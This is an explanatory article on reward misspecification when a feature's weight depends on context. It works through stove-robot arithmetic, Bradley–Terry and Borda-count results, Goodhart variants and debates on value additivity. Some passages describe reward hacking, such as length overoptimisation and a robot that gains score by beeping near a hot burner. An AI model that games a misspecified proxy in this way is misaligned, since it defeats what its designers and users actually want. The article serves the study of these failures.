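# Reward misspecification when a feature's importance depends on context the reward model does not represent

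## What does it mean for a feature's importance to depend on context?

A reward model is a function that scores the behaviour of a robot or other AI system. Engineers use its scores to train the system or to choose among plans before it acts, and they usually fit the function to human judgements. In the simplest reward models, the score is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour or its outcome, such as how far a robot arm stays from a stove or how long an answer is. Each feature has a weight, which sets how much one unit of the feature adds to the score. Reward misspecification occurs when the score ranks behaviour differently from how the designer or user would. One common cause is a weight that is right in some circumstances and wrong in others.

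Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a robot that helps in a kitchen. When the stove is off, the robot can pass straight over it to reach the counter. As the stove heats up, the robot should keep some distance so that the heat does not damage its gripper, and it must stay further away still when the stove is on high. The user always puts safety before speed, but distance from the stove matters more to safety when the stove is hotter. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues call how much a feature matters its saliency, or importance. The context is whatever changes that importance, here the heat of the stove.

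The other examples in *Context Matters* work the same way. A mug near a laptop is a hazard when it is full of coffee and harmless when it is empty. A person may want the robot to carry a heavy block close to the table but not mind how high it lifts a light one. Traditional methods treat each context as a separate task with its own reward, so the robot has to learn from scratch how to behave around a hot stove, even though most of what the person wants is the same as around a cold one. *Context Matters* instead uses calibrated features, whose values are adjusted for the context so that a constant weight on each feature is correct.

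Whether importance varies with context also depends on which features the designer picked. A reward based on the heat reaching the gripper could use the same weight in every kitchen. Distance from the burner is easier to measure, but its importance depends on context.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it hard to say how many seconds of delay a metre of clearance is worth. They find it much easier to look at two behaviours and pick the better one, so many reward models learn from pairwise comparisons. The standard model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B as

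P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

where R is the reward. Dividing through by exp(R(A)) shows that only the difference R(A) − R(B) matters. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%; if A scores one unit higher, it is about 73%, and at three units about 95%. Training adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the choices that people made. Anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out and has no effect on the prediction.

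Developers of language models use the same method in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model by reinforcement learning: it generates answers, the reward model rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on worked examples and on tasks with checkable results, and it is used mainly for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. In one of Lambert's examples, a user panics the night before a presentation and gets either a brusque reply or a warm one. If raters favour the warm reply, the reward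 model learns to score warmth more highly, but their choice doesn't show how much warmth matters to someone who wants a unit conversion.

Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". The true reward is what the designer or user wants, and the proxy reward is what the system optimises. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines a proxy as misspecified whenever it ranks the possible outputs in a different order from the true reward. Its individual scores can therefore be wrong without making it misspecified, as long as the ranking is the same. Context-dependent importance causes trouble because the correct ranking can change with the context.

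### The stove example in numbers

A small version of the kitchen makes this concrete. Let the true reward for a path be

R = w·d + e

where d is the robot's clearance from the stove and e is its efficiency, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When the stove is cold, w = 0, and clearance counts for nothing. When the stove is hot, w = 2. A hot stove appears in 10% of the training data. (The numbers are invented, and a real stove warms by degrees, so the true weight would rise gradually.)

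Suppose a direct path has clearance 0.2 and efficiency 0.9, while a detour has clearance 0.8 and efficiency 0.5. With a cold stove, the direct path scores 0.9 and the detour 0.5. With a hot stove, the direct path scores 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and the detour 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 60% of people choose the direct path when the stove is cold, and about 69% choose the detour when it is hot. Two options form a preference reversal when their correct ranking flips with the context, as it does here.

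A reward model can fail to express this change for either of two reasons, and they call for different repairs.

One is hidden context, which is information that affected the human judgements but is not an input to the reward model. The people who compared the paths could see the glowing burner and chose accordingly. If the training data record only clearance and efficiency, the reward model receives the same four numbers for both kitchens, even though people preferred a different path in each.

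The other is a fixed-weight form. Suppose the engineers add a thermometer and feed its reading h (0 for cold, 1 for hot) into the model as one more term:

R = a·d + b·e + c·h

The model now has the context as an input, but its predictions are no better than before. Both paths cross the same kitchen, so c·h adds the same amount to both scores and doesn't affect which is higher. The weight on clearance, a, is also the same at every temperature. The model needs a term that multiplies heat by clearance, as in R = 2·h·d + e, which reproduces the true reward exactly. Improving the predictions therefore requires both recording the temperature and using a formula that lets it change the weight on clearance.

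Both defects can occur in language models. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is too much. A doctor checking a chart needs the figure, and a paragraph of warnings gets in the way. If the user is a child, the warning and the advice to fetch an adult matter far more than the figure. Both should get a safe and useful answer, but caution deserves a different weight in each case. The context is hidden if the human raters knew who was asking but the reward model receives only the question and the answer. If the developers instead score helpfulness and caution separately and add the two in a fixed proportion, the weight on caution stays the same even when the prompt begins with "I am a paediatrician". Most reward models for language are neural networks that read the whole prompt, so they could adjust the weights to the context but are not guaranteed to. Wang and colleagues attribute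 the gap between proxy and true reward in RLHF to training that reduces diverse, context-dependent values to a single number.

### How this differs from a missing or badly measured feature

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort faulty rewards into three types. In misweighting, the proxy includes the same considerations as the true reward but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, a city wants short commutes and little acceleration, which burns fuel and emits carbon, but its proxy penalises acceleration too lightly. In ontological misspecification, the proxy uses a different measure for the same concept, such as average vehicle velocity instead of commute time. In misspecified scope, the proxy measures the right thing in too few places, as when a city monitors velocity only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. Pan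 and colleagues also test a proxy for pandemic policy that counts health and economic costs but omits political cost.

The stove example is closest to misweighting, but it differs from the traffic case, where acceleration has one correct weight that a designer could use once they learned it. Clearance has no single correct weight, because 0 is wrong when the stove is hot and 2 is wrong when it is cold.

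A badly measured feature is easier to deal with. If the robot's camera misjudges distances, a better camera fixes the problem without any change to the weights. A missing feature needs a new term. If the designer forgot that the robot sometimes spills soup, the reward needs a penalty for spills, which are bad in any kitchen. The stove's heat is also missing from the list, but it is not something the robot should produce more or less of, and giving it its own weight changes nothing, as the thermometer example showed.

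Turney's *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* formalises this difference for classification, in which a program learns to predict a label from a list of features. A primary feature is informative about the label on its own. A contextual feature is informative only in combination with other features. In symbols, X is contextual if p(Y = y | X = x) = p(Y = y) for every x and y, but for some set S of other features, knowing X in addition to S changes the probability of Y. An irrelevant feature is informative neither alone nor in combination. For a program that recognises spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual and the speaker's hair colour is irrelevant.

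Turney gives an example in which every feature and label is either 0 or 1. The label is 1 half the time. If the primary feature is 1, the probability that the label is 1 falls to 0.44, so the best guess is 0. The contextual feature alone leaves the probability at exactly 0.5. If both features are 1, the probability rises to 0.53 and the best guess becomes 1.

Stove heat fits the definition if the label is the path that a person prefers. A thermometer reading alone does not help predict which of the two paths the person will choose, but it can determine the prediction when combined with the two clearances. An engineer who tested candidate features one at a time, and kept only those that predicted people's choices, would therefore discard the thermometer reading. Testing every combination of features would avoid this, but Turney points out that the number of combinations makes this computationally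 intractable in general, so a search for contextual features has to rely on heuristics.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the best-known account of what happens when a system optimises an imperfect proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the measure and the goal differ greatly.

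*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, which Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) illustrates with examples from basketball. Regressional Goodhart means that selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the proxy's error, so a coach who recruits by height alone gets players less able than their height suggested. Extremal Goodhart means that selection reaches a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart means that someone raises the proxy without affecting the goal, like a person who tries to grow taller (the goal) by getting better at basketball (the proxy). Adversarial Goodhart means that another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy, as aspiring professionals do when they lie about their height.

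Context-dependent importance is closest to the extremal variant. Manheim and Garrabrant trace that variant to two sources, a proxy formula that is too simple but happened to fit the observed cases, and a relation between proxy and goal that differs from one region to another. The stove example partly fits both, since a fixed weight near zero fits a data set in which nine stoves in ten are cold, and the hot stove is a region with a different rule. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of a changed relation, the relation changes when the proxy itself passes a threshold, which takes strong selection to reach. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) accordingly places extremal effects late, after regressional and causal ones, as optimisation grows stronger. In the stove example, the relation changes when somebody turns on the burner, so even a robot that optimises weakly can act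 on the wrong weight on its first day.

Overvaluing answer length, a familiar problem in language models, can be mistaken for a case of context-dependent importance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length to illustrate causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. In that example length has no value of its own in any context, so its correct weight is always zero. Its importance would depend on context if some users wanted a full explanation and others, in a hurry, wanted one line.

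## When can fixed weights represent what people want, and when can they not?

Decision theorists have worked out which preferences a sum of separate feature values can reproduce. The preferences must satisfy mutual preferential independence, a condition on how a person trades one feature against another.

### Preferential independence

Suppose a list of attributes describes each option: a path's clearance, its efficiency and the heat of the stove. Split the list into a group X and the remainder Y. Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, define X as preferentially independent of Y if, for all values x1 and x2 of X and all values y1 and y2 of Y,

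the person prefers (x1, y1) to (x2, y1) if and only if they prefer (x1, y2) to (x2, y2).

As long as Y is the same for both options, its value doesn't affect how the person ranks them. For example, a computer buyer might always want the larger screen, whatever the processor and operating system. The attributes are mutually preferentially independent if this condition holds for every possible group X.

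The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, given at least three attributes that matter and some technical conditions such as continuity, a person's preferences fit a sum

V = v1(x1) + v2(x2) + … + vn(xn)

exactly when the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) brought such conditions into everyday decision analysis. (With only two attributes, the sum needs a further condition.) Each v can be any function of its own attribute, so the theorem allows for diminishing returns: the first ten centimetres of clearance may be worth more than the next ten. If an engineer uses these functions as the features, constant weights on them are correct.

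Checking the attributes one at a time is not enough. The table adds a warm stove to the earlier kitchen example and gives clearance an invented weight of 0.5 in that case. The direct path still has clearance 0.2 and efficiency 0.9, and the detour has clearance 0.8 and efficiency 0.5.

| Stove | Weight on clearance | Direct path | Detour | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Direct |
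| Warm | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Direct |
| Hot | 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | Detour |

In both the warm kitchen and the hot one, the user prefers more clearance when efficiency is equal and more efficiency when clearance is equal, so each attribute passes the test by itself. Clearance and efficiency fail it as a group, because the ranking of the two paths depends on the heat. An engineer who checked only whether more clearance is always better would wrongly conclude that a fixed weight was safe.

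### Why an added context term cancels

The thermometer example in the previous section was one case of a general result. Take any model of the form

V(x, c) = w1·φ1(x) + … + wn·φn(x) + g(c)

where x is the behaviour, c is the context, the φs are features of the behaviour and g is any function at all. For two behaviours A and B in the same context,

V(A, c) − V(B, c) = w1·[φ1(A) − φ1(B)] + … + wn·[φn(A) − φn(B)].

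Both scores contain g(c), so it cancels, and nothing on the right-hand side depends on c. The model therefore ranks A and B the same way in every context. If people prefer A in one context and B in another, the right-hand side would have to be both positive and negative. No choice of weights or g can therefore represent even one such reversal, however much data is available. Passing the total through an increasing function, such as one that maps scores to between 0 and 1, doesn't help, because it preserves their order.

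The reversal has to be in people's preferences, and one surprising answer doesn't show that it is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 40% of people pick the detour even when the stove is cold, so an engineer needs enough choices from each kitchen to show that the majority has switched.

A feature's importance can also change without reversing the ranking of the pair the engineer tests. In the example, the detour outscores the direct path only if the weight on clearance exceeds two thirds. The direct path scores higher in both kitchens, but its lead shrinks from 0.4 in the cold kitchen to 0.1 in the warm one, and the predicted share of people who choose it falls from about 60% to about 52%. A fixed-weight model can rank this pair correctly in both kitchens and still misrank another pair. For instance, a path with clearance 0.8 and efficiency 0.8 scores lower than the direct path in the cold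 kitchen (0.8 versus 0.9) but higher in the warm one (1.2 versus 1.0).

The added term can change which option scores higher when the two options lie in different contexts. Suppose the robot can wait for the stove to cool. It then has to compare crossing a cold kitchen later with crossing a hot one now, and the difference between the scores includes g(cold) − g(hot). The term can represent that hot kitchens are generally worse to work in, but it still can't change the order of two paths through the same hot kitchen.

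Comparisons made within the same kitchen contain no information about g, because every possible g fits them equally well. If engineers train a robot's reward on such comparisons and then let the robot switch the burner off, its decision to do so will depend partly on an arbitrary value of g.

### TCP-nets

People rarely express importance as a number. They are more likely to say that journey length matters more than the airline if they have to give a talk the next day, and that otherwise the airline matters more. Brafman and colleagues designed TCP-nets (tradeoff-enhanced conditional preference networks) to represent statements like this.

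A TCP-net extends an older kind of diagram, the CP-net. Each node in a CP-net is an attribute with a table of preferences over its values, and an arrow from one attribute to another means that the preferred value of the second depends on the value of the first. A TCP-net adds links that show which of two attributes is more important. If that depends on the values of other attributes, the link also has a table.

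X is more important than Y given z if any improvement in X outweighs any loss in Y. That is, when z holds and all the remaining attributes are equal, a person who prefers x1 to x2 also prefers (x1, ya) to (x2, yb) for all values ya and yb of Y.

In one of the paper's examples, a traveller is flying from Israel to a conference in the United States. On day flights the traveller, a smoker, likes a stop-over for a cigarette break and prefers business class to economy. Suppose the only seats left are in economy on a flight with a stop-over and in business class on a direct flight. On KLM, the traveller chooses the economy seat. The stop-over matters more than business class there, because the traveller thinks KLM's business class is poor value and likes the idea of visiting the casino at Amsterdam's airport. On British Airways, the traveller chooses the direct flight, because business class matters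 more when the stop-over is at Heathrow, where it is hard to find a nice smoking area.

The traveller wants a stop-over and a business seat on both airlines. Only their relative importance changes between airlines, which is enough to reverse the choice. By the cancellation argument, with the airline as the context, no sum of separate scores for airline, stop-over and class can reproduce these preferences. A reward can reproduce them if the weight on a stop-over depends on the airline. For example, business class could be worth 2 points on either airline, and a stop-over 3 points on KLM but 1 on British Airways.

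People can state preferences that contradict one another, so Brafman and colleagues also give a condition that rules this out. The arrows depend on the values of the attributes that decide importance, such as the airline and the time of day. If the arrows never form a loop, whatever those values are, then at least one complete ranking satisfies all the statements. The proof orders the attributes by importance, and this order varies with the context. *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012) uses the same structure to help find compact numerical value functions that agree with the statements, so a user can state preferences in sentences and a computer can optimise the resulting score.

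The strict definition suits yes-or-no attributes better than measurements. If clearance outranked efficiency in a TCP-net, the robot would accept a detour of any length for one more millimetre of clearance. Brafman and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that a traveller may accept a worse airline for a better departure time, but only if the airline is still among their favourites. To handle such cases, they describe merging the two attributes into one and ranking the combinations directly. For example, stop-over and class become a single attribute with four values, whose ranking depends on the airline and the time of day. This can express any trade-off, but the number of combinations grows quickly when the attributes take many values.

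### Is the weight wrong, or the feature?

Merging attributes also suggests an objection to the whole idea of context-dependent weights. Perhaps the weight was constant all along and the designer defined the feature badly. Algebra supports this, because a weight that changes with context can always become part of the feature:

w(c)·φ = w·φ′(φ, c), where φ′(φ, c) = [w(c)/w]·φ and w is any constant other than zero.

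In the kitchen example, φ′ is heat times clearance (h·d), and its weight is a constant 2. The calibrated features of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues rely on this rewriting.

Philosophers have also replaced a feature whose weight varies with one whose weight is fixed. On one reading of Kant, happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives illustrative values of 6 for a virtuous and happy person, 4 for a virtuous and unhappy one, 2 for a vicious and unhappy one and 0 for a vicious and happy one. Happiness adds 2 for the virtuous person and subtracts 2 for the vicious one, so it has no constant weight. Brown describes Graham Oddie's proposal to replace happiness with desert, which is present when people get what they deserve. Virtue is then worth 4 and desert 2 in every case, which gives the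 same four totals.

In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz argues that whenever values seem not to add up, we should conclude that the list of features is incomplete. For example, he likes cycling and likes music but dislikes the two together, because he then can't focus on either. The ability to focus is a third thing he cares about, so it belongs on the list.

Whether fixed weights can represent a preference depends on the set of features, so a reversal rules them out only for the set in question. But if anything can count as a feature, the claim that fixed weights can represent the preference is empty. Schwarz accepts that one could treat each complete outcome as a single feature with its own value, and then any preference would count as additive.

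The claim becomes substantive again once there are limits on what counts as a feature. Oddie requires features that can vary independently of one another, and Brown shows that this rules out some rankings. Suppose a person who is both virtuous and happy is better than one who is only virtuous, only happy, or neither, and those three cases are equally good. No two independent yes-or-no features can add up to these values. If three of the four combinations have equal totals, changing either feature must make no difference, so the fourth total must be the same too. Brown considers Oddie's requirement arbitrary, partly because it can't be met when the number of possible outcomes is prime.

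In a reward model, it is natural to let φ′ depend on the original feature and the context but not on the other features. Fixed weights can then represent what people want only if the features' contributions to the reward add up within each context. This condition can fail in a kitchen, where moving fast is harmless a metre from a hot stove but risky at five centimetres. Speed and clearance therefore interact even at a constant temperature, and adjusting for heat alone cannot remove the interaction.

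The rewriting also doesn't reduce what must be learned, because whatever was unknown about w(c) is now unknown about φ′. If a robot has only seen stoves that are off or on high, it cannot work out from either formula how much clearance is worth at medium heat. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues train neural networks to learn φ′ from human judgements, so the practical question is how much data that takes.

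Combined features can also cause a technical problem. Schwarz relies on a version of the theorem that assumes restricted solvability. Roughly, if one value of a feature makes an outcome better than some target and another value makes it worse, an intermediate value must match the target exactly. A commenter on his post pointed out that a feature combining happiness with desert might violate this assumption. If the happiness of deserving people always mattered more than that of undeserving people, the feature's possible values could form two separate ranges with a gap between them. Schwarz agreed that the assumption might fail, but thought it might not be a serious constraint.

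### Does any feature always count the same?

Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ in nothing else. James Rachels used this method in 1975 to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. In one case, a man drowns his cousin. In the other, a man arrives with the same plan, finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. Neither man seems to have behaved better. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

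Kagan (1988) rejected this kind of inference in *The additive fallacy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argued that it depends on the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of separate effects, one for each factor. He objected that in another pair of cases, which also differ only in whether someone kills or lets die, killing seems far worse. If Rachels's inference were valid, the two pairs together would prove both that killing is worse than letting die and that it is not. Kagan also asked why the factors should add rather than, say, multiply. Frances Kamm defends a similar view, which she calls the Principle of Contextual Interaction.

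An engineer can make the same mistake with a robot. They might compare two paths past a cold stove that differ only in clearance from the stove, find that people don't mind which one the robot takes, and set the weight on clearance to zero for every kitchen. The experiment is sound, but its result holds only for cold stoves.

Brown replies that Kagan's argument works only against a naive kind of additivity, in which the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. This naive rule fails anyway, because "X and X" means the same as X, so X would have to be worth twice itself, and everything would be worth zero. The mistake is that the rule counts any overlap between X and Y twice. Brown's corrected rule instead adds the value of X to the value of "not X, or Y", which has no overlap with X. The corrected rule is compatible with Kant's view and with any other assignment of values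 to complete outcomes.

The correction preserves addition but gives up constant contributions. It adds the value of virtue to the value of "not virtuous, or happy", which already includes the context, much as φ′ does. Happiness still helps in one case and hurts in the other. Brown doesn't claim otherwise, and describes the stronger view that the values of the smallest parts explain the value of the whole as "very implausible".

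Alm (2004), in *Atomism About Value*, argues that all moral value ultimately comes from morally fundamental features, each of which always contributes the same amount. A feature is fundamental in a given context if no other fact about value determines what it contributes there. Clearance from a stove isn't fundamental, since it matters only because damage to the gripper is bad. Alm could therefore accept that the importance of clearance varies with heat. Features that seem fundamental but still appear to vary are harder for this view to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* gives the example of pleasure, which many people consider good in itself, although pleasure in someone else's pain seems not to be good.

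Even if Alm is right, engineers can't assume that weights are constant, because they choose features that a camera or a program can measure, such as distance in centimetres or length in words. These features are rarely what people ultimately care about.

### Basic and non-basic judgements

The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement basic if the person means it to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. This distinction applies to the human judgements from which reward models learn. "The robot should not burn its gripper to save a second" might be a basic judgement. "The detour is better" is non-basic, because the person would take it back if the stove were cold.

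Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction to language models in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, and argue that many and perhaps most of the comparisons annotators make are non-basic. Which answer is better may depend on the user's education for a technical question, on whether the user is a doctor for a medical question, and on where the user lives for an etiquette question. Annotators usually have to guess these things, which may help explain why they agree only about 65% of the time when choosing between two answers. Pitis and colleagues also built data sets of preference reversals to test whether reward models respond to such differences.

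At least for trade-offs between features, a fixed-weight reward treats every judgement it learns from as basic, meaning that the judgement holds whatever the circumstances. One reversal shows that a judgement is non-basic, but consistent answers can't prove that it is basic, because nobody can check every circumstance. Annotators might prefer the longer paracetamol answer in a thousand conversations and still prefer the shorter one when the user is a doctor.

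## What does a reward model learn when it cannot see the context?

When people's judgements depend on context that the reward model doesn't represent, the model still gives each option a single score, which blends judgements made in different circumstances. Numerical ratings and pairwise comparisons produce different blends, even if the same people supply both.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the situation formally. Let a be an option, such as a path or an answer, and let z be the hidden context, such as the heat of the stove. A person's utility, u(a, z), depends on both, but the reward model has to learn a function û(a) of the option alone. The context varies at random from one judgement to the next. Someone who compares a with b in context z picks the option with the higher utility, or picks at random if the two are equal.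 The share of comparisons that a wins is therefore

p(a, b) = probability that u(a, z) > u(b, z), plus half the probability of a tie.

The hidden context z can be the annotator's identity if developers pool judgements from many annotators, and it is the criterion in use if they merge comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness. It can also stand for random slips of judgement, which lets the model account for noisy choices.

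The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. The hidden context is family income, and perhaps 80% of users come from high-income families. Suppose (with invented values) that the information is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income student, who finds it a minor nuisance. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it is better on average. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

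### Ratings recover the average

Suppose first that people give each option a numerical rating equal to its utility. Least-squares regression chooses û(a) to minimise the average squared error, which expands to

û(a)² − 2·û(a)·E[u(a, z)] + E[u(a, z)²]

where E is the average over contexts. Setting the derivative with respect to û(a) to zero gives û(a) = E[u(a, z)]. The model learns the expected utility of each option.

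In the kitchen example, one stove in ten is hot. The true weight on clearance is 0 for a cold stove and 2 for a hot one. If heat is unrelated to which paths are available, regression learns the average weight, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. This is too high for a cold stove and a tenth of the correct value for a hot one. The direct path then scores 0.94 and the detour 0.66 in every kitchen, so the robot takes the direct path past the burners even when they are hot.

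The average is still a sensible choice for a robot that has no way of detecting heat, as long as it works in kitchens like those in its training data. The learned weight depends on how often the stove was hot:

| Share of training kitchens with a hot stove | Learned weight on clearance | Direct path | Detour | Path the robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.66 | Direct |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.02 | 0.98 | Direct |
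| 50% | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.30 | Detour |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.26 | 1.94 | Detour |

The switch happens when a third of the stoves are hot, because the average weight then reaches two thirds. People's preferences are the same in every row, but a robot trained in restaurants would make needless detours around cold stoves in homes, and one trained in homes would pass too close to hot stoves in restaurants.

### Comparisons recover the Borda count

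With pairwise comparisons, the result is different. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats a randomly chosen member of the set:

BC(a) = [p(a, b1) + p(a, b2) + … + p(a, bn)] / n

Here b1 to bn are all the options, including a itself, and comparing a with itself counts as half a win. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

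The proof rests on what must be true when training has finished. No small change to any score can then improve the fit. Leaving aside a small term that keeps the scores from growing without limit, this requires that for every option a,

total wins the model predicts for a = total wins a has in the data.

The predicted total for a is the sum of the Bradley–Terry probabilities that a beats each option, and each probability rises with a's score. If a won more often than b, it must have the higher score. With an equal or lower score, its predicted chance against every opponent would be no better than b's, so its predicted total could not be higher, which would contradict the data.

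A count of wins does not measure how much each win was worth. Suppose the stove is hot 10% of the time and the weight on clearance near a hot stove is 20 instead of 2. A near route (clearance 0, efficiency 1) is always worth 1. A far route (clearance 1, efficiency 0) is worth 20 when the stove is hot and 0 when it is cold, so its average value is 2 and ratings would favour it. But the near route wins the 90% of comparisons in which the stove is cold, so it gets the higher score. Any hot-stove weight above 1 produces the same choices.

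Noise in people's choices carries some information about strength of preference, because people make more mistakes when two options are close. This helps when the stakes are small. In the original example, with a hot weight of 2, people who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model pick the direct path over the detour about 57% of the time overall. That corresponds to a score difference of 0.28, which matches the difference between the two average rewards. With a hot weight of 20, however, practically everyone already takes the detour when the stove is hot. Raising the weight further can't change their choices, so people still pick the direct path in about 66% of all comparisons.

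Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference by showing that an option's Borda count equals its percentile among all the options in each context, averaged over contexts. An option therefore scores no higher for being far ahead of the next-best option than for being slightly ahead. They point out that this can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the Pell Grant case, however, it works against the students who have the most at stake.

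In one of their simulations, the options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number. An option of 0.8 or more is worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability, so on average it is also worth its own number. Expected utility therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1. The learned scores instead followed the Borda count closely and dropped at 0.8. By the formula, the options from 0.8 to 1 have the same Borda counts as those from 0.35 to 0.45.

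A better algorithm can't always solve the problem, because the comparison data may not show which option is better on average. Suppose option A is always worth 0. Option B is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability in one population, and 1 or −3 in another. On average, B is better than A in the first population and worse in the second, but each option wins half the comparisons in both. Any method that uses only these comparisons must give both populations the same ranking, which will be wrong for one of them.

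The two approaches agree if the context shifts each option's utility by an independent random amount from the same distribution. Context-dependent importance breaks this condition because changing a feature's weight has the most effect on options that have a lot of the feature. For example, the heat of the stove changes the value of the far route by 20 but doesn't change the value of the near route.

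### How another feature can absorb the missing context

So far, the stove's heat has been unrelated to every feature the model represents. If the heat is related to one of those features, the model can give that feature the wrong weight. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

Suppose half the training kitchens have a hot stove, and the true weights on clearance are the original ones. Each training pair contains two equally efficient paths, a far one with clearance 1 and a near one with clearance 0. The robots beep as they take the far path in 80% of the hot kitchens and 20% of the cold ones. Nobody cares about the beep. People report that the far path is better by 2 in a hot kitchen and by 0 in a cold one.

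Among the pairs with a beep, 80% come from hot kitchens, so the far path's average lead is 1.6. Only 20% of the pairs without a beep come from hot kitchens, so the average lead there is 0.4. Regression fits both averages with a weight of 0.4 on clearance and 1.2 on beeping. If the data had not included the beep, the weight on clearance would have been 1.

The error in a feature's weight equals the omitted term's weight times how much that term rises, on average, per unit increase in the feature, with the other features held constant. Here the omitted term is heat times clearance, with a weight of 2. It averages 0.8 in pairs with a beep and 0.2 in pairs without, so the beep gets a weight of 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2.

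The beep is a rough proxy for heat, and it improves predictions as long as the two stay correlated. The correlation breaks once the robot can choose when to beep. Driving right past a hot burner while beeping scores 1.2, and a silent path at a safe distance scores only 0.4. A clue that is the same for both options, such as the hum of an extractor fan, can't gain a weight this way because it cancels out, as the thermometer reading does.

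A model that can adjust its weights may use such a clue correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues found one in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They wanted the criterion to be hidden, but most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model trained on both parts could infer the criterion from the prompt. To remove the clue, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

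They then trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels and the combined set, and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 4% and the combined model for 25%. At judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts, the combined model was nearly as accurate as the helpfulness model (68% versus 73%), while the harmlessness model did no better than chance. The combined model was therefore a compromise, performing worse on each measure than the model trained for it. The relabelling makes this test artificial, and GPT-3.5 agreed with the original human labels only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion. The paper also proposes distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores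 for each option instead of a single score.

### Why the choice of pairs matters

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from all the options, and a reward model that can give any option any score. Real training satisfies none of these assumptions exactly.

Another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that the learned ranking can depend on which pairs are compared. Option A is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest. Option B is worth 3 in 90% of contexts and 1 in the rest, and option C is always worth 2. A has the highest average value, at 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C. It also beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B beats C 90% of the time, which gives B the highest Borda count, so Bradley–Terry training ranks B first. If C were removed, A would come first.

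*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition under which a Bradley–Terry model can fit a set of comparisons. It must be possible to assign each option a positive number so that the odds of one option beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds must therefore multiply along a chain of comparisons. In the example, A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1 and B beats C at 9 to 1, so A would have to beat C at 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time. A actually beats C 60% of the time, so no set of scores can reproduce all three results.

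Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, training finds the closest available fit and gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The ranking therefore depends partly on which comparisons the engineers collect. If they rarely compare B with C, the other two pairs dominate and A comes first, but if all three pairs are equally common, B comes first.

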